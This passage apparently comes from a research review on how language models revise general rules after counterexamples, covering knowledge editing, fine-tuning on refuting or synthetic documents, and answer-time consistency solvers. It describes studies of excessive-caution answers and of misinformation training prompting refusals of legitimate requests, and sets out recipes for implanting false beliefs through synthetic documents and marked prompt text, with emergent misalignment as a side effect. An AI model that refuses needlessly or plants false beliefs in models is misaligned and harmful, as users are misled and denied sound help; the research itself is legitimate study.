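Whether this happens depends on the list of questions. RippleEdits avoids the problem only because all its questions are about named entities. Exempting every general claim from the locality requirement would be the wrong fix, because an edit about platypus eggs shouldn't stop a model from believing that mammals are warm-blooded.

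An experimenter needs a separate list of claims for each logical relation to the edit. The model should give up claims that the edit refutes, including "all mammals bear live young" and "no mammal lays eggs", and keep those it doesn't refute, including "most mammals bear live young" and the generic "mammals bear live young". Some claims, such as a forecast about how a newly discovered mammal reproduces, should change only slightly and don't belong in either score. The experimenter can't sort the claims by topic, because all of them are about mammals and their young.

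### One rule in three forms

If editing an instance leaves the rule untouched, one reason might be that the model handles the two in different places. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

Their benchmark, RuleEdit-200, contains 200 rules from mathematics and physics, extending an earlier set of 80. Each edit replaces a true rule with a false one, so that the model can't give the expected answer from memory. For example, the geometric mean of a and b is really √(ab), but the edit makes it √(a + b). The benchmark expresses each new rule in three forms:

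- **Formula:** G = √(a + b)
- **Description:** taking the square root of the sum of the numbers
- **Instance:** the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is √(16 + 9) = 5

Before editing anything, Wang and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find out which layers matter for each form. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is" and record the probability of the right answer, 9.
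2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "geometric mean", which makes the right answer less probable.
3. Keep the noise but restore the original state of one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

For layer l and answer y, the effect is

r(l) = p(y | noisy prompt, layer l restored) − p(y | noisy prompt)

In all four models tested, the effect for formulas and descriptions peaked in early layers, and the effect for instances peaked in middle layers. The 1,000 prompts for each form were 200 prompts repeated five times.

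The editing method follows this division. It changes the early layers to produce the new formula and description, and changes the middle layers separately to produce the new instance. Wang and colleagues built it on MEMIT. For the early layers, it looks for weights W that turn each input vector k into the intended output vector v, by minimizing

Σ‖Wk − v‖² over formulas + Σ‖Wk − v‖² over descriptions

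and for the middle layers it minimizes the same sum over instances alone.

Two scores apply to rules. Rule understanding measures whether the edited model is consistent across the three forms, and instance portability measures whether it applies the new rule to new numbers.

| Model | Peak layers, formula and description | Peak layers, instance | Rule understanding, MEMIT | Rule understanding, two-part edit | Portability, MEMIT | Portability, two-part edit |
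|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2–4 | 13–15 | 11.3% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3–5 | 12–14 | 20.3% | 85.5% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3–5 | 12–14 | 19.6% | 87.6% | 39.9% | 64.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7–9 | 15–16 | 12.4% | 45.9% | 26.6% | 41.2% |

After the edit, GPT-J correctly calculated the "geometric mean" of 12 and 13 as √25 = 5, but the side effects were considerable. When asked for the formula for the arithmetic mean, GPT-J gave an answer about the geometric mean. No model scored above 53% on locality.

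The large gains in rule understanding owe little to the choice of layers. Wang and colleagues gave MEMIT one form of the rule at a time and averaged the results, whereas the two-part edit received all three forms. They also tried supplying all three forms but editing the usual layers, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the results for Qwen2-7B:

| Edit | Rule understanding | Portability |
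|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| Three forms, separate updates, usual layers | 82.5% | 50.6% |
| Three forms, one joint update, usual layers | 84.3% | 51.4% |
| Two-part edit | 87.6% | 64.6% |

Supplying all three forms accounts for 63 of the 68 points gained in rule understanding. The developer has written the consequences into the edit, as with Huang and colleagues' lists of facts to change. The choice of layers matters more for new instances, where it adds about 13 points.

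### Whether separate layers explain the failure

These results suggest that an edit to a layer mostly changes the layer's output for inputs similar to the one it targeted. A question about a rule passes through every layer, so an edit in the middle layers could affect the answer, but it will barely do so if the question produces a very different input at the edited layer. Gradient similarity leads to much the same prediction without reference to layers.

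The evidence for this mechanism is thin. RuleEdit-200's instances require arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues note that other studies associate the middle layers with calculation. The peaks may therefore show where the model works out an answer rather than where it stores an instance. "The platypus lays eggs" needs no calculation, so a model might handle it differently. Zhou and colleagues point out that causal tracing doesn't always identify the layers where editing works, although the improvement on new instances suggests that it was useful here.

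MEMIT's low scores for rule understanding, between 11 and 20%, suggest that editing one form of a rule seldom changes the others. Some of those edits must have supplied only the instance, so they tested the upward direction, from instance to rule. But Wang and colleagues report only the average over the three forms, so we can't tell how often editing an instance changed the formula.

Even a separate score for those edits would be hard to interpret. The claim that the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 5 contradicts the old formula, √(ab), which gives 12. A model that accepted the claim should stop applying that formula to all numbers. However, the claim doesn't establish that the new formula is √(a + b), because (a + b)/5 also gives 5. The reasonable response is to withdraw the old rule without adopting a particular replacement, but RuleEdit-200 gives credit only for the replacement. The old formula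 is also a definition, so a sensible reasoner would reject the new instance as a miscalculation, whereas a biologist who sees a platypus lay an egg can't dismiss the observation on those grounds.

Researchers could test whether location matters by editing an exception to an empirical rule into the early layers, the middle layers, or both. If the model dropped the rule only when the edit included the early layers, the separation between layers would be a good explanation. If it kept the rule in all three cases, the more likely cause would be a lack of training in revision, as Hase and colleagues argue.

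## Training on documents that say a claim is false

A developer can also correct a model by fine-tuning it on ordinary texts, such as articles explaining that the platypus lays eggs. Articles that correct a mistake usually repeat it first. An article might state that all mammals bear live young, call this a myth, and then describe the platypus. Recent experiments suggest that a model trained on such articles could learn the myth without learning the correction.

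### Warnings with little effect

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents that presented invented claims with warnings that they were false. The model's belief rate, which is how often its answers treated the claims as true, rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterwards. Training on documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings reduced the increase by only about 4%.

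The model didn't make this mistake when the same documents were in its prompt, so it could interpret the warnings. But training on them didn't teach it that the claims were false. The mistake largely disappeared when the denial was part of the sentence ("X did not happen") instead of a separate warning.

An earlier study had found much the same with a different model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning, which works in three steps:

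1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model write thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
3. Fine-tune the target model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

They used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and in most tests implanted one claim at a time in Llama-3.3-70B. The 24 false claims ranged from plausible news (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022) to what they call egregious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

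In one variation, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified which parts were false. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. A notice attributing the document to "Makebelievistan" was no more effective. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized that the documents were false.

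Only one variation prevented belief in every group of claims. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend the claims were true even though they were false. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

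Warnings also failed to stop a model from learning to write insecure code. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code under labels such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on unlabelled insecure code and 16.7% with no fine-tuning. These rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so the samples were probably small. Every output of the model trained on labelled code also included the label, so it had learned to write bad code together with its warning, which doesn't show that it treated the code as good.

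### Why training might miss the denial

One explanation starts from what fine-tuning rewards. Suppose a document contains a warning w followed by a sentence c that states the false claim. Training raises the probability of the whole passage:

log P(w, c) = log P(w) + log P(c | w)

Training can raise the second term by making c more likely only after a warning, or by making it more likely everywhere. Both solutions fit the documents equally well, the same problem Ye and colleagues identified in knowledge editing.

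A denial inside the sentence has a different effect from a warning in a separate sentence. Training on "the platypus does not bear live young" makes "does not" more likely after "the platypus". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so "bears" becomes less likely. When the warning is a separate sentence, the claim has the same wording as in a text that asserts it.

This doesn't explain why the model learns the general solution instead of the restricted one. Models can learn to limit some behaviors to contexts that contain a marker. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe puts a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. The tag made the model less likely to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations, but did little to reduce its belief in the claim when asked about it. The model learned to limit when it mentioned the claim, but it didn't learn to treat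 the claim as true only in tagged documents.

Enkhbayar offers a similar account, in which models learn what tends to follow a context but not why it is there. A probe inside a second small model, Gemma-2-2B, was trained on unlabelled insecure code and also flagged the labelled code every time. This is weak support for the account, because the labelled code really was insecure and a good detector should have flagged it.

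Labels can affect what a model learns when the training data shows what they mean. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and the training data included examples of how the chatbots actually behaved. The fine-tuned models learned to answer in line with the source that had been right more often. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found that models also absorbed new statements from a reliable source more than those from an unreliable one, although the differences were small. In contrast, Slocum and colleagues found no effect from replacing the people and institutions in their documents with more or less credible ones. Their documents didn't show the model how often each source had been right, and a warning alone doesn't show this either.

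### Refutations that repeat the rule

If training affects general claims the way it affects the invented ones, an article that repeats "all mammals bear live young" in order to refute it could make a model more likely to affirm the rule. The article would also make the model more likely to affirm that the platypus lays eggs, so the refutation could leave the model more confident in both the rule and its counterexample.

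This is a hypothesis, and its predictions depend on how the article words the correction:

| Training text | Repeats the rule's wording? | Possible effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "All mammals bear live young." This is a myth. | Yes, with a separate denial | Strengthens it |
| Not all mammals bear live young. | Yes, with the denial in the same sentence | Weakens it, if "not all" works like "did not" |
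| Some mammals lay eggs. | No | Weakens it |
| The platypus lays eggs. | No | Little change, unless the model works out the consequence |

The second row is the hardest to predict because "not all mammals bear live young" contains the universal claim word for word, whereas a denial of a particular event changes the words around the verb.

None of these studies trained a model on a counterexample to a rule it already accepted and then asked about the rule. Slocum and colleagues implanted some general claims, including the gravity law, but these were false claims that the documents supported. The disclaimers said these claims were false but gave no counterexample. The small GPT-2 experiment in *Epistemology of Language Models* comes closer. Direct denials changed the model's answers about general claims, but contrary observations didn't, which fits the table.

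The platypus is again too well known to be a good test, especially since disclaimers did reduce belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. An obscure rule and exception would be a better test because the model might have no information about them outside the documents, as with the claims Mayne and colleagues invented.

There is also evidence that training on labelled falsehoods can help models reject new ones. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections, and mixed them with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers. They fine-tuned four older models, with 4 to 8 billion weights each, on this mixture. The average rejection rate on 200 unseen false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. A model trained only on health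 claims rejected 84% of new health claims and about 65% of claims about politics and science.

The form of training may explain the difference. Raza and colleagues trained the models to respond to a false claim with its correction and penalized them for repeating or endorsing it. Mayne and colleagues trained theirs to predict the whole document, including the false claim. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues implanted claims through conversations, belief was weaker if the model learned to predict only the assistant's replies than if it also learned to predict the user's messages.

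However, all 200 claims in the rejection test were false, so a model that had become more likely to reject any claim would also have scored better. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training could make models reject legitimate requests that resemble misinformation.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted claim

A model that repeats a new claim may have learned only the sentence. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

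- **Generality:** Does the model use the claim in related tasks and reasoning?
- **Robustness:** Does it keep the claim after scrutiny and argument?
- **Internal representation:** Do its hidden states for the claim resemble those for true statements?

One of the false claims Slocum and colleagues used was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model generalized the claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. None of the bakery questions included the claim. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. They discarded ambiguous answers, so the results don't show how often a model hedged.

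To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions it caused.

The researchers compared training on synthetic documents with two other ways of implanting a claim: the best of 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts) and the editing method AlphaEdit.

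| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect questions and tasks | Mostly used the claim | Mostly didn't use it | Mostly used the claim |
| Told to scrutinize its beliefs | Often gave it up | Held up poorly | Mostly kept it |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave it up | Held up poorly | Mostly kept it |

The egregious claims were the main exception to the success of training on synthetic documents. Models adopted some of them, but those beliefs were more fragile. The comparison also puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. It links one subject to one object at a time, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into many single-sentence edits. Using more rewordings of each edit didn't help consistently.

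When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Upward propagation might fail in a similar way, with many rewordings of "the platypus lays eggs" teaching the model that fact without changing its general rule about mammals. Documents that discuss what the platypus means for the definition of a mammal would be more likely to change the rule, though they would partly teach the correction directly.

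Extra reasoning rarely made the model abandon an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering and instructed it to look for contradictions with other known facts. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still gave 450°F as the best temperature. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning deeply held beliefs.

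Of these tests, the debate is the closest to presenting a counterexample. If the implanted claim is general, an opponent who points out its contradictions may be offering counterexamples or something similar. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their claims and often tried to persuade the opponent. Slocum and colleagues rightly count this as a sign of deep belief, but it also means that a model can score high on robustness because it won't revise a false rule. They didn't report whether the models accepted the opponent's individual points, so the debates don't establish that models accept counterexamples and still keep the general claim.

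### Beliefs that depend on the question

A model can use even a deeply implanted claim in one task and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. By the definition of belief as a stable disposition, that model only partly believed the law. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns more generally that researchers can't assume an implanted belief is genuine, since the model may be playing a role or responding to the context.

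Probes of the models' hidden states gave similarly mixed results. A standard truth probe classified most claims implanted through documents as true. Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction in the hidden states of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. This stricter probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. The probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' style, so its results don't prove that the model disbelieves the claims it flagged.

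Two groups had more trouble than Slocum and colleagues in getting models to use what they had learned. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, mostly with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Their models recalled implanted facts when asked directly, but often didn't apply them in later tasks. For example, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect when the model rewrites a specific program. Documents about that kind of software worked better. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about topics such as factory farming changed models' answers to closely related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior in practical tasks.

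A correction about the platypus could fail in the same way, because a model asked about all mammals might not use what it learned from the new documents.

### Stating a fact without believing it

Training a model to state something it doesn't believe may also have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then wrote wrong answers to new questions, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favored the right ones. It also began to behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics solutions and more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

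They then changed one fact at a time, as a developer would when updating a model. For each of 12 recent events, they generated two sets of questions and answers that asserted the same false outcome. For the first set, they told a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a coherent account of a world in which the outcome had happened. The fine-tuning data contained only the questions and answers, not these instructions.

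All the fine-tuned models asserted the false outcome. To find out what they still represented as true, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truthfulness probe, which gives each statement a score:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated text. A large positive value means the model still represents the original fact as true, while a value near zero or below means the false claim has replaced it.

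Among models trained on the first set of documents, survival of the old belief correlated almost perfectly with misaligned answers to one set of test questions (r = 0.96). The coherent accounts usually replaced the old belief more fully and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Automatic filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the documents in either set.

Twelve facts is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't prove that the leftover belief causes the bad behavior. But if it does, true corrections could have the same side effect, because a true correction can contradict the model's beliefs just as a falsehood would. Training a model only to answer no to "Do all mammals bear live young?" might leave the old rule in place. Training it on an explanation of how monotremes reproduce, and why zoologists still class them as mammals, would probably work better. Villegas-Suarez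 and colleagues tested claims about particular events, so it is unknown whether this holds for general rules.

### Treating the prompt as the model's own knowledge

Training on synthetic documents has to be repeated for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) tried to avoid this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* by training a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt.

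Sutradhar and Roger started with about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas. Each training example put one fact in the marked place and followed it with a document written as though the fact were true. They trained the model to predict the document but not the fact. They also included true facts, so that the marker wouldn't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations, so that the model would behave normally without a marked fact.

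They then tested facts that the model hadn't seen in training. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

The trained model also used the facts indirectly. On questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, it came close to models trained on thousands of documents about the one fact being tested. For instance, after the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it calculated the company's age from that date. Sutradhar and Roger didn't put a counterexample in the prompt and ask about the rule it refutes, though their method would make this easy to try.

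The beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back. In this test, the user first asked whether the fact was accurate, then said it contradicted reliable sources, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references that stated the opposite. The model passed only if it asserted the fact at the start and maintained it after both rebuttals. It did better than an untrained model with the same prompt, but worse than models trained on documents about that one fact.

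These rebuttals gave no details, so the test measures how well a model resists pressure more than how well it weighs evidence. The facts were also false, so a model that gives them up ends up with the right answer.

A separate test did include specific contrary evidence. In one example, the prompt told a Llama-3.1-8B version of the model that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978. The user then mentioned business records showing a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975. The model accepted that the company had an early office in Albuquerque but still maintained that it began in 1978, which the evidence contradicts. However, the claim concerned a single company, and Sutradhar and Roger chose their examples from answers in which the model kept its belief.

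Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate and made the model more resistant to push-back, though still less resistant than models trained on one fact. They point out that the model may simply have learned not to mention the prompt. They also looked for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" in its hidden states as it answered. These were about as weak as when the model stated true facts, which suggests that it wasn't internally rejecting the claims.

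The method worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the model acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger count the cited answers as failures because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. For a user who supplies a counterexample, a cited answer could be just as good, since a model can cite the prompt for the platypus fact and still withdraw the rule.

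## Contradictory answers and methods that repair them at answer time

Editing and fine-tuning change a model's weights but may not revise the general claim. Researchers have also tried repairing contradictions as the model answers, without changing its weights. This first requires a way to find contradictions among the model's answers to related questions.

### Scoring answers against a list of rules

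Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt in *BeliefBank*. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, about 12,525 statements such as "a poodle is a dog", covering 85 animals and plants. They stored the answers in a memory outside the model and supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail".

A rule applies when the system affirms its first half, and the system violates it by not affirming the second. The score is

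consistency = 1 − (rules violated / rules that apply)

If a system says a poodle is a dog and then breaks one of four rules about dogs, its consistency on those rules is 75%.

Kassner and colleagues repaired the answers with a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the true-or-false assignment with the smallest total penalty. Changing an answer adds a larger penalty if the model was more confident in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to that rule's weight. For example, Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which breaks the rules. Marking "a pine is a plant" false would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver marked "a pine is a vertebrate" false.

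The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8, measured by F1, which penalizes both missed truths and affirmed falsehoods. Without the solver, putting relevant earlier answers in the prompt raised F1 to 79.5. Much of the improvement came from removing false yes answers. Macaw had answered yes even when asked whether a poodle is a bathroom. Making answers consistent can also make a correct one wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice.

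BeliefBank can't show the failure with the platypus, because its rules are fixed. The solver can leave a rule violated if satisfying it would add a larger penalty, but it never removes the rule. If the list included "if X is a mammal, X bears live young", a system that described the platypus correctly would get a lower consistency score. Kassner and colleagues suggested getting the rules from the model too and treating them as beliefs, so that the solver could reject a rule, but they left this for later work.

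### One question in five versions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured consistency in newer models without a list of rules. They wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. They used six kinds of change, which would affect "all mammals bear live young" or similar sentences as follows:

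- The contrapositive is "anything that doesn't bear live young isn't a mammal".
- Double negation gives "it is not the case that not all mammals bear live young".
- Quantifier rewriting gives "there is no mammal that doesn't bear live young".
- A negation flip asks whether the claim is false, so the correct answer reverses.
- De Morgan's laws turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B".
- The passive voice changes only the wording and serves as a control.

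A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly.

| Model | Base question | Whole family | Contrapositive | Double negation | Quantifier rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 78.3% |
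| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 90.0% |

Having to get five answers right instead of one explains little of GPT-5.4-mini's drop. If it answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 95% of the families. It was weakest on the contrapositive and double negation, while it scored 98.7% on the passive voice.

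Some of these errors are failed inferences rather than contradictions between beliefs. In one family, the base question gives the premises that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The contrapositive version replaces the first premise with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining." A model that gets only the second version wrong has failed to draw an inference from a less convenient premise.

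The gap between scores on base questions and on whole families was only 1.7 percentage points for o4-mini, a reasoning model, compared with 38.6 for GPT-5.4-mini. Increasing reasoning effort closed much of GPT-5.4-mini's gap but left GPT-5.4's family score at 86.6%. That model improved from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on families about quantifiers.

The quantifier errors came from excessive caution. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen counted all 119 as wrong. The model may have answered this way because, in strict logic, "all F are G" doesn't guarantee that any F exists, so inferring "some F are G" takes an extra assumption. Outside the quantifier families, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning was consistent on 97.7% of families.

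Quantifiers matter for the platypus because correcting the rule depends on an equivalence between "not all" and "some are not":

¬∀x(Fx → Gx) ↔ ∃x(Fx ∧ ¬Gx)

A model that accepts the platypus as a counterexample has accepted an instance of the right-hand side. If it then treats the left-hand side as undetermined, it no longer affirms the rule, but it hasn't recognized that the rule is false. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model takes this step with its own beliefs, because each family restates one problem.

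### Constraints on a model's probabilities

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, looked for inconsistency in the probabilities that models assign to individual words. They used PROBCT, a test suite covering five constraints, on 12 models that had only been pretrained and had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Constraint | Example | Models' scores |
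|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal | 35–81% |
| Forward implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 45–83% |
| Negation | A golden retriever either is or is not a dog, but not both | 16–23% |
| Exclusive categories | It is a mammal or a reptile, but not both | 49–68% |
| Exclusive places | Paris is in France or Germany, but not both | 9–32% |

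The score is the share of examples on which a model satisfies the constraint better than chance. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of p₁ and "mammal" a probability of p₂, after an adjustment for how many other words would fit. The implication fails only if the first statement holds and the second doesn't, so the model satisfies it with probability

1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

When both probabilities are 0.5, this equals 0.75, the chance level. A model with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.5 gets only 0.55 and fails.

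Larger models often did worse. Among the Gemma 3 models, the implication score fell from 79.7% for the smallest to 45.2% for the largest. The larger models gave more probability to the specific word than to the broad one. "A golden retriever is a dog" is the more natural sentence, so this preference may come from wording, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

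None of the five constraints is written to revise a rule because of an exception, though transitivity could do so in principle. If A and B together imply C, then someone who accepts A and rejects C has to reject B. For example, someone who accepts that the platypus is a mammal but denies that it bears live young has to reject the rule that all mammals bear live young. But PROBCT's examples come from databases of facts in which the golden retriever is a mammal like every other dog, so they give no reason to reject the rule that all dogs are mammals.

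### Choosing the most probable consistent answers

BeliefBank needed people to supply its rules. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, had a second model find the logical relations instead. Their method, ConCoRD, has three steps:

1. The main model proposes answers and gives a probability for each.
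2. A model trained to compare sentences judges whether one answer entails or contradicts another.
3. A MaxSAT solver looks for the combination of answers with the highest overall score.

An answer with probability p multiplies the score by its odds, p/(1 − p), if the solver keeps it and leaves the score unchanged if it doesn't. If the second model has confidence r that two answers are related in a certain way, breaking that relation multiplies the score by 1 − r.

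Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three claims that can't all be true, assuming that a species either lays eggs or bears live young. The solver multiplies the claims' odds, so it drops the claim with the lowest odds.

| Claim | Probability | Log-odds | If the rule were at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mammals bear live young | 0.90 | **2.20** | 4.60 |
| The platypus is a mammal | 0.97 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
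| The platypus lays eggs | 0.95 | 2.94 | **2.94** |

In the first case, the solver correctly drops the rule. When the model's confidence in the rule is 0.99, the solver instead rejects the claim that the platypus lays eggs. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims it holds with 90% confidence are true.

The model's confidence is most likely to be wrong for universal claims. Its confidence that all mammals give birth to live young could exceed 0.99 if it only reflected how common live birth is among mammals. The probabilities in the example are inconsistent. If the platypus is a mammal with probability 0.97 and lays eggs with probability 0.95, both are true with probability at least 0.92, so the rule can have a probability of at most 0.08. The solver can make the final answers consistent, but it chooses which to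 keep using probabilities that can't all be right.

The solver may also leave the contradiction in place. If the second model assigns only an 80% probability to the claims conflicting, the penalty for keeping all three claims is −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61, less than the 2.20 penalty for dropping the rule. In this example, the solver repairs the contradiction only if that probability is above about 89%.

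ConCoRD compares answers two at a time, so it must be extended to handle a clash among three claims. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) allows rules that join several statements, each with its own confidence, and a solver finds the most probable combination exactly.

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. With a larger Macaw model, it corrected 723 wrong answers but made 277 correct answers wrong. The solver took less than 4 milliseconds per question, though running the second model adds computation. These results are now of historical interest. As in BeliefBank, the solver could change answers about particular animals but not the rules.

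### Repairs that protect the rule

Mitchell and colleagues added a feature, "entailment correction", that would make it harder for the solver to give up a universal claim. They worried that one consequence marked false, perhaps by mistake, would make the solver drop a belief whose other consequences were nearly all true. The correction gives full credit only when a belief and its consequence are both true. If the solver rejects the belief, each consequence multiplies the score by √(1 − r).

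Take a belief with ten consequences, nine true and one false, and r = 0.9 for each. Leaving aside the model's own probabilities, the scores are:

| | Keep the belief | Drop the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 0.1 | 1 |
| With the correction | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The correction changes the solver's weighting from 10 to 1 for dropping the belief to 10,000 to 1 for keeping it. Keeping the belief is sensible for a generic claim such as "birds fly", but wrong for a universal claim such as "all birds fly". The correction improved ConCoRD's scores in most of the tests, but none of the tests included a true exception to a universal claim.

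A more recent method protects whichever answer came first. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, a set of premises and then five to eight related questions. After each answer, a program translates it into logic and checks it against the premises and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the program identifies the conflicting answers and the model proposes a repair. On their 390 cases, this raised the share of question sets without a contradiction from 56% to 94%, with little change in accuracy on individual questions. The models didn't achieve this by answering "unknown" more often.

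When several repairs would work, the method picks the one that retracts the fewest earlier answers. If neither the rule nor the exception is in the premises, the order of the questions would decide which answer it keeps. Suppose a model first says that all mammals bear live young and then says that the platypus lays eggs. The method would change the answer about the platypus, because that retracts no earlier answer. If the questions came in the opposite order, it would keep the answer about the platypus and change the one about mammals.

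If the model has accepted the counterexample, an experimenter can solve both problems simply by fixing it as true. Salla and colleagues never revise the premises, so the experimenter could add the exception to them. ConCoRD can also fix a statement as true, which Mitchell and colleagues used to add new information. For the platypus, the experimenter has to fix both that it lays eggs and that it is a mammal. If only the egg-laying is fixed and the rule stays at 0.99, the solver will mark "the platypus is a mammal" as false, because that statement's weight of 3.48 is less than the rule's 4.60.

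### Asking the model again

Other recent methods use no solver. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks a model about a statement and its negation separately. If one is true, the other must be false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. When the answers break these rules, the method asks follow-up questions, such as whether the premises entail the statement or its negation.

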